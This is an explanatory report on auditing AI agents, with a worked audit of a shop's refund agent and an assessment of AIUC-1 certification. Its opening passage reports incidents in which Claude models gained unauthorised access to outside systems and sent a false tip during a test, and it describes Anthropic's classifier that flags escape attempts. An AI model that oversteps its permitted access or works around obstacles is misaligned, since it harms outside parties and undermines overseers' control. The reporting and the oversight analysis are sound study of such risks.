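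Anthropic was reviewing old test transcripts during that time. It had begun in July with cybersecurity tests and left tasks it considered lower-risk until last, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found no other cases as severe as four known incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic found the false tip 19 days after publishing that result.

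It is unclear whether the search included the Philadelphia test. Even if it did, a search for break-ins could easily miss an ordinary form that the model filled in without breaching anything. People could not have read everything instead, because at one minute each, the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would take one person about 153,000 hours, or roughly 90 years of full-time work. With logs this large, the people who choose the search criteria and the order of review largely decide which problems the company finds. An auditor should ask who they are and what they decided to leave until last.

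The nine days after the discovery are harder to excuse. Anthropic said it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete. It may have needed the review to confirm what the model had sent and where. But the police said Anthropic had shut down the testing process on 28 September, so it already knew enough that day to act. It could have called the police then and sent the details later. A failure plan with a deadline for notifying affected outsiders would have settled in advance when to call.

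A legal deadline might not have shortened the delay. Article 73 of the AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report most serious incidents after becoming aware of them. The false tip would probably not qualify as a serious incident, which requires consequences such as death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Even if it had qualified, the nine days after the discovery would have been within the limit, and the 72 days before it would not have counted, so a company that rarely reads its logs can easily meet this kind of deadline.

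Anthropic, as an organisation, partly answered for the delay. It met the police, who questioned the company's conduct and called the two-month delay "unacceptable". On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes the tip alongside other incidents and calls their real-world impact "minimal". The company also briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It attributed most of the incidents to "persistence", the model's tendency to work around obstacles instead of stopping, and suggested that in this one Claude was only producing example content. These statements explain the model's behaviour better than why a person took so long to notice it.

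The press accounts name the model and the company, but no employee who approved the test, set the order of the review or decided when to call the police. This may be acceptable, because Bovens allows an organisation to be the actor, and publicly naming the engineer who ran the test could have put that engineer in a moral crumple zone. But within the company, someone should have had to answer for each decision, and an auditor would ask for the names.

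The police had limited power as a forum. They could question Anthropic and criticise it publicly, but the main consequences in the October coverage were bad publicity and changes that Anthropic chose to make. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent third-party verification. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These reasons are sensible, but withholding the names makes the other incidents harder for outsiders to check.

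Anthropic has also worked on detecting problems sooner. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gain internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The Philadelphia test was designed to use live websites, so an ordinary form submission might not have triggered an alert. Anthropic says that separate tooling blocked all the cases from its October report in testing. An auditor would want to test this tooling on forms that the developers had not seen, and to find out who receives an alert sent at 11:27 on a Saturday night.

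## A worked audit of one system

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The shop and its figures are invented, but the auditor's steps draw on published guidance. The main sources are the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), HITRUST's assessment procedures, and ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023). ForHumanity is a non-profit that writes criteria for audits of AI systems.

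The agent reads a customer's request, looks up the order and decides whether to give a refund. It pays refunds of up to €100 on its own. Larger ones wait for a reviewer from the customer-service team. During the calendar year under audit, the shop's payment provider paid 40,000 refunds, 5,700 of them above €100. Reviewers refused another 300. The auditor starts work the following January.

### Scope

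ForHumanity has the company define the "target of evaluation" in its contract with the auditor, including where the process begins and ends. The shop proposes to end the scope when the agent sends a payment instruction. The auditor asks to extend it until the payment provider confirms the refund, because the money doesn't leave the shop until then. Without that extension, the audit would miss one of the two problems it finds.

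The audit also has to cover more than the language model. In July 2026, AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, sent the Financial Stability Board a *Response to Consultation* that lists what an assessment of an agent may need to include. The list includes the model version, the agent's instructions, its tools and permissions, the points where a person approves something, and limits on amounts and volume. For the shop, that means also auditing the order database, the payment tool, the review screen and the log.

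The shop wants the audit to exclude the warehouse system that scans returned parcels. ForHumanity allows a company to exclude a connected system if it documents and justifies the boundary. The auditor accepts the exclusion but keeps the scan results in scope, since the agent will pay a refund if it receives a false "parcel returned" message.

The shop updated the model from version 4.1 to version 4.2 on 12 June. AIUC says a new model version should trigger a reassessment. The auditor therefore checks who approved the update and tests refunds from both before and after it, because a clean result from April would be weak evidence about version 4.2.

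### Criteria

AIUC-1 alone would not give the auditor enough to test human review. In the July 2026 text, C007 (flagging risky outputs) and C009 (intervention) are both optional. Under D003, which covers tool calls, companies should restrict the agent to approved tools and cap its transactions. Human approval of sensitive actions is supplemental, so a shop could meet D003's core controls without any human reviewers. AIUC gives the hypothetical example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. It lists human approval as evidence only where the company has selected that control.

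This shop has selected both optional requirements, and it limits the agent to ten refunds a minute. It has also made promises more specific than anything in AIUC-1. The auditor and the shop agree to use them as criteria:

1. A trained reviewer approves every refund above €100 before the shop pays it.
2. After a reviewer presses the stop button, no refund leaves the shop more than 60 seconds later.
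3. The log has an entry for every refund the agent pays, with the model version and the reviewer, if there was one.
4. Software compares each day's payments with the log, and the payments analyst investigates any difference within two working days.

Auditors also decide in advance what counts as a failure. HUD OIG's *Attribute Sampling* (2024), guidance from the inspector general of the US housing department, has auditors define the test's objective, the population and what counts as an exception before they begin. For the first criterion, the population is every refund above €100, and an exception is any such refund paid without a trained reviewer's prior approval. A refund approved one minute after payment is an exception even if the customer deserved the money. Without a definition set in advance, the shop could later argue that late approvals were close enough.

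### Evidence requests

The auditor asks for the following records:

- the complete list of refunds, which the auditor downloads directly from the payment provider
- the agent's log and the review tool's record of decisions
- the reviewers' rota and training records
- the change history of the €100 limit and of the logging settings
- the daily comparison reports and the analyst's notes on them
- records of every use of the stop button

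In response to the last request, the shop says that nobody needed the stop button all year. HITRUST does not let assessors accept such a statement on inquiry alone. If a company reports that it made no system changes, for example, the assessor has to check the change log. Here the auditor searches the agent's status history and finds twelve stops, one a month, all tests by the shop's engineers.

The table ranks the evidence for each domain.

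| What the auditor wants to know | Weak | Adequate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: do large refunds wait for review? | Policy that people review large refunds | Dated configuration with the €100 limit and its change history | The auditor requests a €101 refund and sees whether it waits |
| Safety: are the reviews sound? | Attendance list from a training course | Training records that predate each reviewer's first case, with the rota | The auditor decides a random sample of cases again |
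| Safety: can staff stop the agent? | Screenshot of the stop button | Dated record of the shop's own tests | Timed test that continues until payments cease |
| Accountability: is the log complete? | Logging policy | Dated logging configuration with example entries | Match of every payment with the log |
| Accountability: can an outsider reconstruct a refund? | Diagram of what the system records | Full records of a refund the shop chose | Trace of a refund the auditor chose at random |
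| Accountability: does someone follow up gaps? | Procedure that names a role | The analyst's dated notes | Check of those notes against the payment provider's records |

Published guidance broadly supports this ranking. ForHumanity does not accept high-level policies as proof of implementation. It lets auditors replace a prescribed method with one that gives more assurance, but not less. *The Full Inventory*, by the AI assurance firm Resaro, says that a polished policy manual "with no evidence of use tells an assurer very little". By contrast, the policies and screenshots that myctrl.tools lists as typical evidence for AIUC-1 would mostly fall in the first two columns.

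Most of the strong tests show only what happens on the day they are run. If the auditor's €101 request waits for approval in January, the limit works in January. The auditor also needs the configuration's change history to show that nobody had raised the limit the previous spring.

### Tests of human oversight

The auditor first reads the review criteria, which require reviewers to compare the request with the order, look at the customer's photos or the return scan, and check for earlier refunds. With the €100 threshold alone, a customer could make twenty false claims of €90 without anyone reviewing them. The shop therefore also limits each customer to three automatic refunds a month. The auditor tests this limit with four small requests from a test account, and the agent passes the fourth to the shop's fraud team.

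The two regular reviewers appear to have had enough time over the whole year, but they needed help in January. The year's 6,000 cases took 600 hours at six minutes each, and two reviewers who each spend two hours a day on refunds have about 1,000 hours in 250 working days. In January, after Christmas, 1,260 of those cases arrived. That is 60 cases, or six hours of work, on each of the month's 21 working days, and the two reviewers have only four hours a day between them. The rota shows that a third reviewer helped for two hours a day that month, which was just enough.

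The auditor compares the names in the review tool with the training records. All three reviewers completed the shop's course before their first case. The course covers automation bias, as ForHumanity requires for people who oversee AI systems. Resaro warns that workload and incentives can make "rubber-stamping the path of least resistance", so the auditor also asks how managers rate the reviewers' work. The shop pays no bonus for fast reviews, which would be an obvious example of such an incentive.

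Next, the auditor sits beside one of the reviewers for an hour. The reviewer completes ten cases and opens the order and the photos each time. Her screen shows the agent's recommendation in large green letters above the evidence, so she reads its answer before forming her own. None of the documents mentioned this layout, and it breaks none of the agreed criteria, but the auditor notes it for the report. To see whether the hour was typical, the auditor looks up the reviewer's times in the review tool. Her median for the year was five and a half minutes a case, close to the six the auditor observed.

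The stop button needs a live test, which the auditor would schedule in the audit plan under ForHumanity's manual. Employees order goods on their own cards and request twelve refunds below €100. At 10:06:00 the auditor asks a reviewer to press the button. Four seconds later the agent's status changes to "stopped", and the agent takes no new requests. The auditor keeps watching the payment provider's list and sees all twelve test refunds go out at 10:15, after the agent has stopped.

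The agent does not pay customers directly. It puts each refund in a queue, which the payment provider collects every fifteen minutes, and the stop button has no effect on the queue. The shop's engineers had tested the button every month, but they checked only the agent's status. HITRUST has assessors examine whether a company measures how well a control performs and whether it deals with the problems it identifies. The shop could have shown twelve successful measurements, although none of them covered the queue. An assessor using HITRUST's suggested test, which is to confirm that operators can intervene in the agent's actions, could also have missed the problem by watching for only four seconds.

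The auditor tests approvals by matching all 5,700 refunds above €100 with the review tool's records. A computer can do this in seconds, so there is no need to sample. All but one of the refunds have an approval that predates the refund. The exception is a refund of €310 on 8 December, which the auditor sets aside until after examining the log.

### What a sample of 59 can show

Software can check that an approval exists, but a person has to judge whether it was right. Reading all 5,699 approvals at six minutes each would take about 570 hours, so the auditor has software pick 59 at random. A colleague who knows the refund rules decides each case again without seeing the reviewer's decision, and agrees with the reviewers in all 59.

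The number 59 comes from a short calculation. If 5% of all approvals were wrong, the chance that a randomly chosen one is right would be 0.95, and the chance that all 59 are right would be

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048, or just under 5%.

A clean sample would be even less likely at a higher failure rate, so the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the approvals were wrong. With 58 records, the chance of a clean sample at a 5% failure rate would be 5.1%, just over the 5% limit. Population size hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a sample of 59 would work as well for 40,000 refunds as for 5,699.

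"Below about 5%" still leaves room for some 280 wrong approvals a year. The sample is also very poor at finding rare failures. If one approval in 1,000 is wrong, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.999⁵⁹ = 0.057, or about 6%.

At that rate the shop would make about six wrong approvals a year, and the auditor would most likely see none of them. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, the auditor would have to read more than 2,000 cases. A clean sample is therefore weak evidence against a rare but very costly failure. An automatic limit or a test aimed at that failure is more useful.

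Certification schemes often accept smaller samples. *Successful Sampling for HITRUST Certification*, by the HITRUST assessment firm Wolf & Company, lists the scheme's minimum as 25 items for a manual control that staff perform as needed, if the population has 250 or more. The table shows the effect of the smaller sample.

| Records sampled, with no failures | Failure rate the result supports, at 95% confidence | Chance of including a failure that occurs once in 1,000 cases |
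|---|---|---|
| 25 | Below about 11% | 2.5% |
| 59 | Below about 5% | 6% |
| 300 | Below about 1% | 26% |

A minimum sample of 25 is defensible if the assessor also has other evidence, such as an observed review and a tested configuration. On its own, a sample of that size could miss a control that fails one time in ten. The auditor samples 25 of the 300 refusals, where a mistake costs the shop nothing but leaves a customer without money she is owed. All 25 are justified, which is evidence that fewer than about 11% of the refusals were wrong.

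These figures hold only if the 59 cases are drawn at random from the whole population, rather than picked by the shop. The auditor also reads twenty cases from the third reviewer's first week, when mistakes seemed most likely. These can reveal problems, but they cannot count towards the 59 because the auditor chose them deliberately.

If the auditor had found one wrong approval among the 59 records, they could only have said that the failure rate was below about 7.8%. To support a rate below 5% with one failure, they would have needed a sample of 93 records. Even a sample with no failures shows only that the reviewers approved the right cases among those the agent sent them. The auditor would need a test with deliberate errors to find out whether the reviewers would catch an unusual mistake by the agent.

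### Tests of the audit trail

The shop's third criterion requires more than the published schemes do. HITRUST does not require a log to identify the person who reviewed the output. AIUC-1 makes a record of human approvals part of a supplemental control. The Cloud Security Alliance comes closer, since it has auditors check that they can audit outputs that a person overrode, rejected or changed.

The auditor checks that any list is complete before relying on it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) describe how an auditor of a company that develops models obtains an inventory of the models and compares it with the records of training runs and deployments before drawing a sample. In this audit, the auditor adds up the payment provider's list of refunds and finds that the total agrees with the shop's bank statements.

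#### Sixty missing entries

The provider's list has 40,000 payments, and the agent's log has 39,940 entries for refunds paid. The difference of 60 could mean that 60 entries are missing or, for example, that 75 are missing and 15 others record refunds the shop never paid. The auditor therefore matches log entries to payments one by one, using the payment reference. Every log entry has a matching payment, and 60 payments have no entry.

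The payments analyst had already looked into 14 of them, and her notes give two explanations. The auditor confirms both in the provider's records and then finds the cause of the other 46:

- Eleven were refunds of delivery costs that staff had paid by hand on the provider's website. The provider recorded the employees' own accounts. The agent had no part in these payments, so the log is right to omit them.
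- Three were duplicates. The connection to the provider timed out, the agent's software sent the payment again, and the customer received the money twice. The software wrote only one entry for each pair.
- Forty-six dated from 8 December, when the disk of the log server was full for about five hours. The agent went on paying refunds, and the software discarded the entries.

The last group matters most because nobody can establish what the agent read before it decided, or whether it followed its instructions. The auditor can still use the provider and the order database to work out who received the money and when. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check that a company detects dropped log events, has a fallback for when logging fails, and alerts the person responsible immediately. The shop had no fallback. It relied on the daily comparison, which listed all 46 payments the next morning,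 but the analyst's notes end in October. The shop could make the agent pause whenever logging fails, although a full disk would then delay every customer's refund.

Seven of the 46 refunds were above €100. The review tool's own database, which was working that day, contains approvals for six of them. The seventh, the €310 payment that the auditor had set aside, probably went out without a review, but with no log entry the auditor cannot tell whether the agent bypassed the reviewers or an employee released the payment some other way. HITRUST puts its requirements on human intervention and logging in the same assessment domain, and this payment is a good reason to test them together.

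A random sample of 59 payments would very likely have missed all of this. Only 0.15% of the payments had no log entry, so the sample would have had about an 8% chance of including even one of them. Matching two complete lists, where they exist, is cheaper and more reliable than sampling.

#### One refund from request to payment

Matching shows that a payment has an entry, but not that the entry is useful. To test that, the auditor picks one refund above €100 at random, R-18342 for a pair of headphones, and follows it through every system.

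1. At 14:02:11 on 9 May, the shop's web server records a request from the customer, who writes that the headphones arrived broken.
2. At 14:02:15, the agent's log shows a call to the order database, which returns a price of €149 and a delivery date of 6 May.
3. At 14:02:19, the log shows that model version 4.1 recommended a full refund.
4. At 14:40:03, reviewer 2 opens the case in the review tool. She approves it at 14:45:30.
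5. At 14:45:31, the agent's log shows the payment instruction, with the reviewer's number.
6. At 15:00:04, the payment provider records a refund of €149.

The auditor checks each link against a record from another source. The shop's release history confirms that version 4.1 was running on 9 May. This check would have been impossible if the log had recorded only "latest version", as it might have if the shop had never set a specific version to use. The rota shows that reviewer 2 was working that afternoon. The provider's records show that the refund went to the card used to buy the headphones, as it should.

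The recorded order of events depends on the clocks, and the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors confirm that all systems take their time from a reliable source. The shop's log and the provider's records differ by two seconds, which is negligible here because the payment followed the approval by more than fourteen minutes.

The log also includes the model's explanation of why the customer deserved a refund. The auditor reads it but does not rely on it, and AIUC also recommends treating such text as an unverified explanation. The request, the database's reply and the payment are better evidence of what happened.

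One successful trace shows only that the records can fit together, so the auditor repeats it for three more refund requests, one from after the June update, one from the January rush and one that a reviewer refused. Tracing forward from a request can reveal a customer whose case disappeared. The auditor also works backwards from two payments to the original requests, which can reveal money that nobody asked for. All six traces are complete.

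### How the auditor writes up the findings

In a finding, the auditor compares what they observed with the agreed criterion, identifies the cause and estimates the consequences. The finding also needs enough detail for another auditor to repeat the test. According to Wolf & Company, HITRUST recommends that assessors record who performed each test, the date, the procedure and the population size. The auditor also cannot omit unfavorable results. HUD OIG requires auditors to report every material instance of noncompliance, including those found in a sample.

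The shop decides how to fix the problems. ForHumanity bars auditors from helping a client prepare for its audit, since they would later be judging their own advice. The Cloud Security Alliance then has auditors check that each finding has a remediation plan with an owner, dates, a status and evidence of completion. They also check that someone has verified the fix in the live system. The first finding below concerns a badly designed control, and the second concerns a well-designed control that nobody carried out.

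#### Finding 1: the stop button does not stop payments

The shop requires that no refund go out more than 60 seconds after a reviewer presses the stop button. In a live test on 12 January, a reviewer pressed it at 10:06:00. The agent stopped four seconds later, but twelve refunds already in the payment queue went out at 10:15, nine minutes after the stop.

The button controls the agent and not the queue. The queue's settings have not changed since before the audit year began, so the fault existed all year. The reviewer acted correctly, and more training would make no difference. The engineers' monthly tests did not reveal the fault because they checked only the agent's status.

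The system does not meet the criterion, because the shop could pay out up to €15,000 in refunds that no person has reviewed after someone has tried to stop them. The queue can hold up to fifteen minutes of refunds, and the agent can issue up to ten a minute, each for up to €100.

The head of payments has committed to changing the button by 28 February so that it also freezes the queue. The auditor will then repeat the timed test, and will close the finding after one successful test if the shop also extends its monthly tests to the payment provider's list.

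#### Finding 2: nobody read the daily comparison for two months

Under the shop's criterion, the payments analyst must investigate any difference between the payments and the log within two working days. The control is well designed. The software produced a report every day of the year, and the reports listed all 60 payments that had no log entry. Until 31 October the analyst investigated every difference on time, and the auditor confirmed her explanations.

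She left the company on that date. The shop's procedure names a deputy, but nobody had told the deputy about the task, and the reports kept arriving in the former analyst's mailbox. Nobody opened any of the 61 reports from November and December, including the 9 December report, which listed 46 payments.

As a result, the shop did not notice that its log had failed for five hours. It cannot show how the agent decided those 46 refunds or explain why one of them, for €310, has no recorded approval. The control did not operate effectively in the last two months of the year.

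The head of finance has given the task to a new analyst and briefed the deputy. This finding will take longer to close than the first, because a promise to read the reports doesn't show that anyone is reading them. According to Wolf & Company, HITRUST's minimum sample for a daily control is 25 days, so the auditor will return after at least 25 more reports have gone out and check what the new analyst did with each one.

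## How much a certificate proves

Few people who deal with the online shop will read its auditor's findings on the stop button and the unread reports. If the shop earns a certificate, most will see only the certificate, perhaps as the AIUC-1 mark that Lagonsin describes in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry.

Suppose a hotel chain wants an AI agent to change bookings and pay refunds, and finds a supplier whose agent holds an AIUC-1 certificate. The chain's purchasing manager concludes that people oversee the agent and that someone will answer for its mistakes. She can rely on that conclusion only if the certificate covers the agent her hotels will use and the auditor examined its oversight controls. The controls must also have worked all year and still work after the latest update, and the auditor must have been willing to report any failures.

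### What the certificate covers

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The supplier therefore decides which product to certify, and with which tools and data. It could certify an agent that answers questions about breakfast, then sell the hotel chain a version that also pays refunds. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. If the scope is as vague as "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer uses.

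The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, a maker of sales-coaching software, likewise describes AIUC-1 as covering "a specific AI system or product", so a supplier with five products may have certified only one.

AIUC accepts much of this. In its July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC proposed stating that a provider's certificates "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a bank has properly configured and controlled a particular AI system. The same applies to the hotel chain, which sets its own refund limits and decides which employees handle difficult cases. The supplier's auditor examines neither. AIUC-1 includes a document that divides security responsibilities between supplier and customer, but it is optional.

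### Optional review and required logging

Human review of flagged outputs (C007) and user intervention (C009) were optional in July 2026. Logging (E015) was mandatory in April, and AIUC did not call it optional in its July response. The manager should check whether the revision due in October changed this.

| Requirement | Status | What a buyer may infer from the certificate alone | What to ask for |
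|---|---|---|---|
| C007, human review | Optional | Nothing about whether anyone reviews outputs | Last month's flags and review decisions |
| C009, intervention | Optional | Nothing about whether anyone can stop the agent | A timed test of the stop function |
| E015, logging | Mandatory in April; not called optional in July | An auditor saw evidence of logging and log storage | The complete record of one refund |

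The manager also can't infer that nobody reviews the agent's outputs, because the supplier may have selected C007. To find out, she needs the list of optional requirements in the auditor's report.

There is a reasonable case for treating logging and human review differently. Almost every agent benefits from a log, but one that only gives out breakfast times has little need for human review. AIUC-1 also requires automatic safeguards against harmful outputs and unsafe tool calls. But that agent and one that issues refunds can carry the same mark, and a buyer who sees only the mark may assume that a person checks the refunds.

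A supplier that selected C009 may still not have given its own staff a way to intervene, because the core controls in the July text mention only users. For the hotel chain, the user may be a guest who has no power over anyone else's booking.

A required log helps with accountability, but the record of human approvals is a supplemental part of E015. A certified supplier might therefore be able to show that its agent paid €900 to the wrong guest, but not whether anyone had approved the payment.

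### A twelve-month certificate for a changing system

Fin, a company that sells customer-service agents, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that an AIUC-1 certificate is valid for twelve months if technical testing takes place at least every three months. AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the outside auditors' material, and revises the standard every quarter. If the hotel chain's supplier earned its certificate on 1 August 2026, AIUC would be due to revise the standard four times before the certificate expired.

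The technical testing can be extensive. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, reports that its agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories for AIUC-1, or about 417 per category if the tests were evenly spread. Even if an agent passed all 417, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 0.7% of the time in situations like those tested. At 10,000 such conversations a day, that could still mean about 70 failures daily.

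Faults can also last much longer if only the annual audit can reveal them. If a fault appears at a random time, the next quarterly test is six weeks away on average and three months at most. If the supplier's reviewers quit and nobody replaces them, the next audit is six months away on average and could be almost a year away. Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly results, but they would not show that the reviewers were gone.

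Fin says the whole certification process takes roughly four to ten weeks. In that time an auditor can inspect a year of records if the supplier has kept them, but a new agent may have only a few weeks of history. SOC 2, the American accountants' report on a service company's controls, deals with this by having two types. Type 1 covers the design of controls on one date, and Type 2 also covers their operation over a period. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes an offering launched in October that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. A buyer should check which period each part covers.

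Suppliers often change their agents between audits. AIUC-1 has them define which changes need approval, and one of its examples is a change of 10% in test performance. Suppose a supplier makes three edits to an agent's instructions, each lowering performance by 4%. None reaches 10%, but together they lower it by about 11.5%. A draft requirement from HITRUST has no such threshold. Companies must document, test and approve every change of AI model before using the new one, and read the release notes when an outside developer updates a model. However, an edit to the agent's instructions might not count as a change of model, and halving the review team would not.

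AIUC's advice to the FSB is broader than either requirement. AIUC lists changes that should lead a bank to reassess a system, including changes to human oversight, approval thresholds and the number of customers. It also suggests recording the configuration assessed, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of testing, open findings and the accountable owner. The hotel manager would learn far more from that record than from the certificate.

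### One company in several roles

Zeltser's most serious criticism is of the roles AIUC combines. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, by contrast, come from certification bodies that a separate organisation has accredited. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that AIUC's arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. Under AIUC-1, suppliers appoint "expert third parties" for the quarterly tests. When AIUC does the testing, it is independent of the supplier but has a stake in the success of its own certificate.

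The outside auditors have a conflict too, because the supplier chooses and pays them. An auditor who reports many problems may lose the client to a firm that promises a quick audit, and Zeltser says such promises have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. Suppliers also have a growing choice of auditors; the accounting firm Sensiba (2026), for example, announced its full accreditation for AIUC-1 in November. More competition could lower prices, but it also helps suppliers find a lenient auditor.

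Zeltser considers credit rating the closest precedent, since companies pay the agencies that rate them. This arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, supports the concern. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had auditors assigned to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the usual arrangement to report falsely that a pollution reading met the legal limit. Because the changes were made together, the method of payment may account for only part of the improvement. AI suppliers operate in a different setting, but the incentives are similar.

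The AICPA's involvement offers a partial safeguard. According to Bramwell, the AICPA and AIUC call their certification the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports must follow professional independence rules that limit their financial ties to clients, but the rules still let the client choose and pay the auditor.

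### AIUC's reply

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies (Zeltser). Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, argued in Fortune (2025) that insurance and standards "go hand-in-hand". An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes does have good reason to check whether anyone can stop the agent. This is a better answer than the rating agencies had, since the agencies did not insure the bonds they rated.

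The strength of the incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Kvist told VentureBeat that the balance sheets of large insurers would back the policies. Suppose a supplier with weak controls would pay AIUC €50,000, and the weakness adds a 5% chance of an insured loss of €2 million. The expected loss is

0.05 × €2,000,000 = €100,000.

If AIUC bore all of the loss, it would lose €50,000 on average by certifying the supplier, leaving premiums aside. If it bore 10%, its expected share would be €10,000 and it would gain €40,000 on average. In this example, AIUC has a direct financial reason to refuse only if it bears more than half of the loss. It also has an indirect reason, because the large insurers might stop backing its policies after a run of claims. A buyer could ask what share AIUC keeps and whether those insurers have examined the standard themselves.

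An insurer can also accept a risky agent and charge more. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that profiles start-ups, reports that AIUC gives safer systems better terms and requires companies to fix problems in riskier ones before it will insure them. Requiring fixes does more for oversight than raising the premium, since a company can pay a higher premium without adding any human reviewers.

The insurance covers losses from causes such as hallucinations, data leaks, defamatory outputs and faulty tool actions. An insurer has much less reason to worry about harm that never leads to a claim. If the agent wrongly denies a guest a €60 refund and she gives up, neither the supplier nor its insurer loses anything. Poor oversight may lead to thousands of such cases before one large claim.

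In its response to the FSB, AIUC disclosed "a commercial interest in the adoption of third-party assurance" and recommended that banks be free to use any suitable framework whose scope, testing methods and conflicts of interest are transparent. It did not use the insurance argument. It should also have disclosed that it sells insurance, which its statement of interest doesn't mention.

In its response, AIUC is otherwise candid about what certificates can do. It distinguishes certification, which ordinarily shows conformity with set criteria, from assurance that a particular system's controls are well designed and work where the system is used. It adds that neither guarantees safety or transfers accountability to the assessor. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence", because the same blind spot would affect many buyers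 at once. That warning would apply to AIUC-1 if it became as dominant as its backers hope.

### AI Assurance Levels

A certificate would be more informative if it showed how far the auditor had relied on the company's word. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for developers of the most capable models:

- At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. This is the best of current practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier developers.
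- At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors take progressively less for granted. At AAL-4 they can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them about anything significant. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

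Auditors might have access to a model's internals, training processes, governance records and staff, depending on the level. A comparable scale for the hotel chain's supplier might start with an auditor who tests the agent and reads the supplier's description of its review team. A more thorough auditor would interview the reviewers and take their decisions directly from the database. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to establish that the supplier hadn't staged the reviews for the audit.

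Brundage and colleagues also call for measures to make auditors more independent, including mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Under AIUC-1, AIUC itself controls accreditation. Two of the paper's authors work for AIUC, although the paper notes that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

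The levels do not solve the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own auditors. An auditor with deeper access may find more to report but may be no more willing to report it. The paper calls for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

### Continuous automated auditing

Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, if the supplier's certificate named model version 5.1, it would stop applying when version 5.2 went live.

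*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes continuous assurance in place of occasional audits. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where companies use software to monitor their defences all the time. Under this proposal, a company breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and links each to a control and a source of evidence. Software turns the evidence into a pass or fail and then combines the results for each claim, system and organisation.

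For the refund agent, the software might test the claim "people review high-risk refunds" with three checks: the review queue is switched on, no case has waited more than four hours, and every refund above the limit has an approval. If someone switched the queue off, the software could report it within minutes.

The evidence for this framework is thin. Lupo and colleagues compared thirteen existing frameworks on a benchmark they designed, and found that the existing frameworks relied on documents and lacked automation and continuous monitoring. Their own framework reached the benchmark's Level 4, "posture-ready". They also applied it to one case, mapping Australia's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot. These results show that the framework has the features its designers consider important, but not that it catches more failures than an annual audit.

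Combining many checks into one result is also difficult. Suppose the supplier runs 200 checks a day, each with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, and the overall result is a pass only if every check passes. Even with nothing wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 0.63,

so the result would be a fail on almost two days in three, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. If the supplier used an average instead, a broken stop button would lower the score from 100% to 99.5%.

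Software also cannot easily detect whether a reviewer thought about a case. A supplier that knows the checks can adjust its system to pass them. Someone still has to read the results and act on them, and at the online shop nobody read the daily reports for two months.

Continuous monitoring and periodic assessment work better together. Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for things that change quickly, such as settings, extra reviews after major changes or incidents, and periodic in-depth assessment of things that change more slowly, such as governance. For human oversight, software could monitor the review queue while an auditor periodically checks staffing and tests whether reviewers catch deliberate errors.

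### Whether certification changes outcomes

AIUC-1 has helped suppliers sell. Kvist told VentureBeat that independent tests had helped Ada, a customer-support company, win a contract with one of the five largest social media companies. But a contract is not evidence that fewer customers came to harm. There is also little history to study, because AIUC-1 launched in 2025 and no supplier could have renewed a twelve-month certificate more than once by December 2026.

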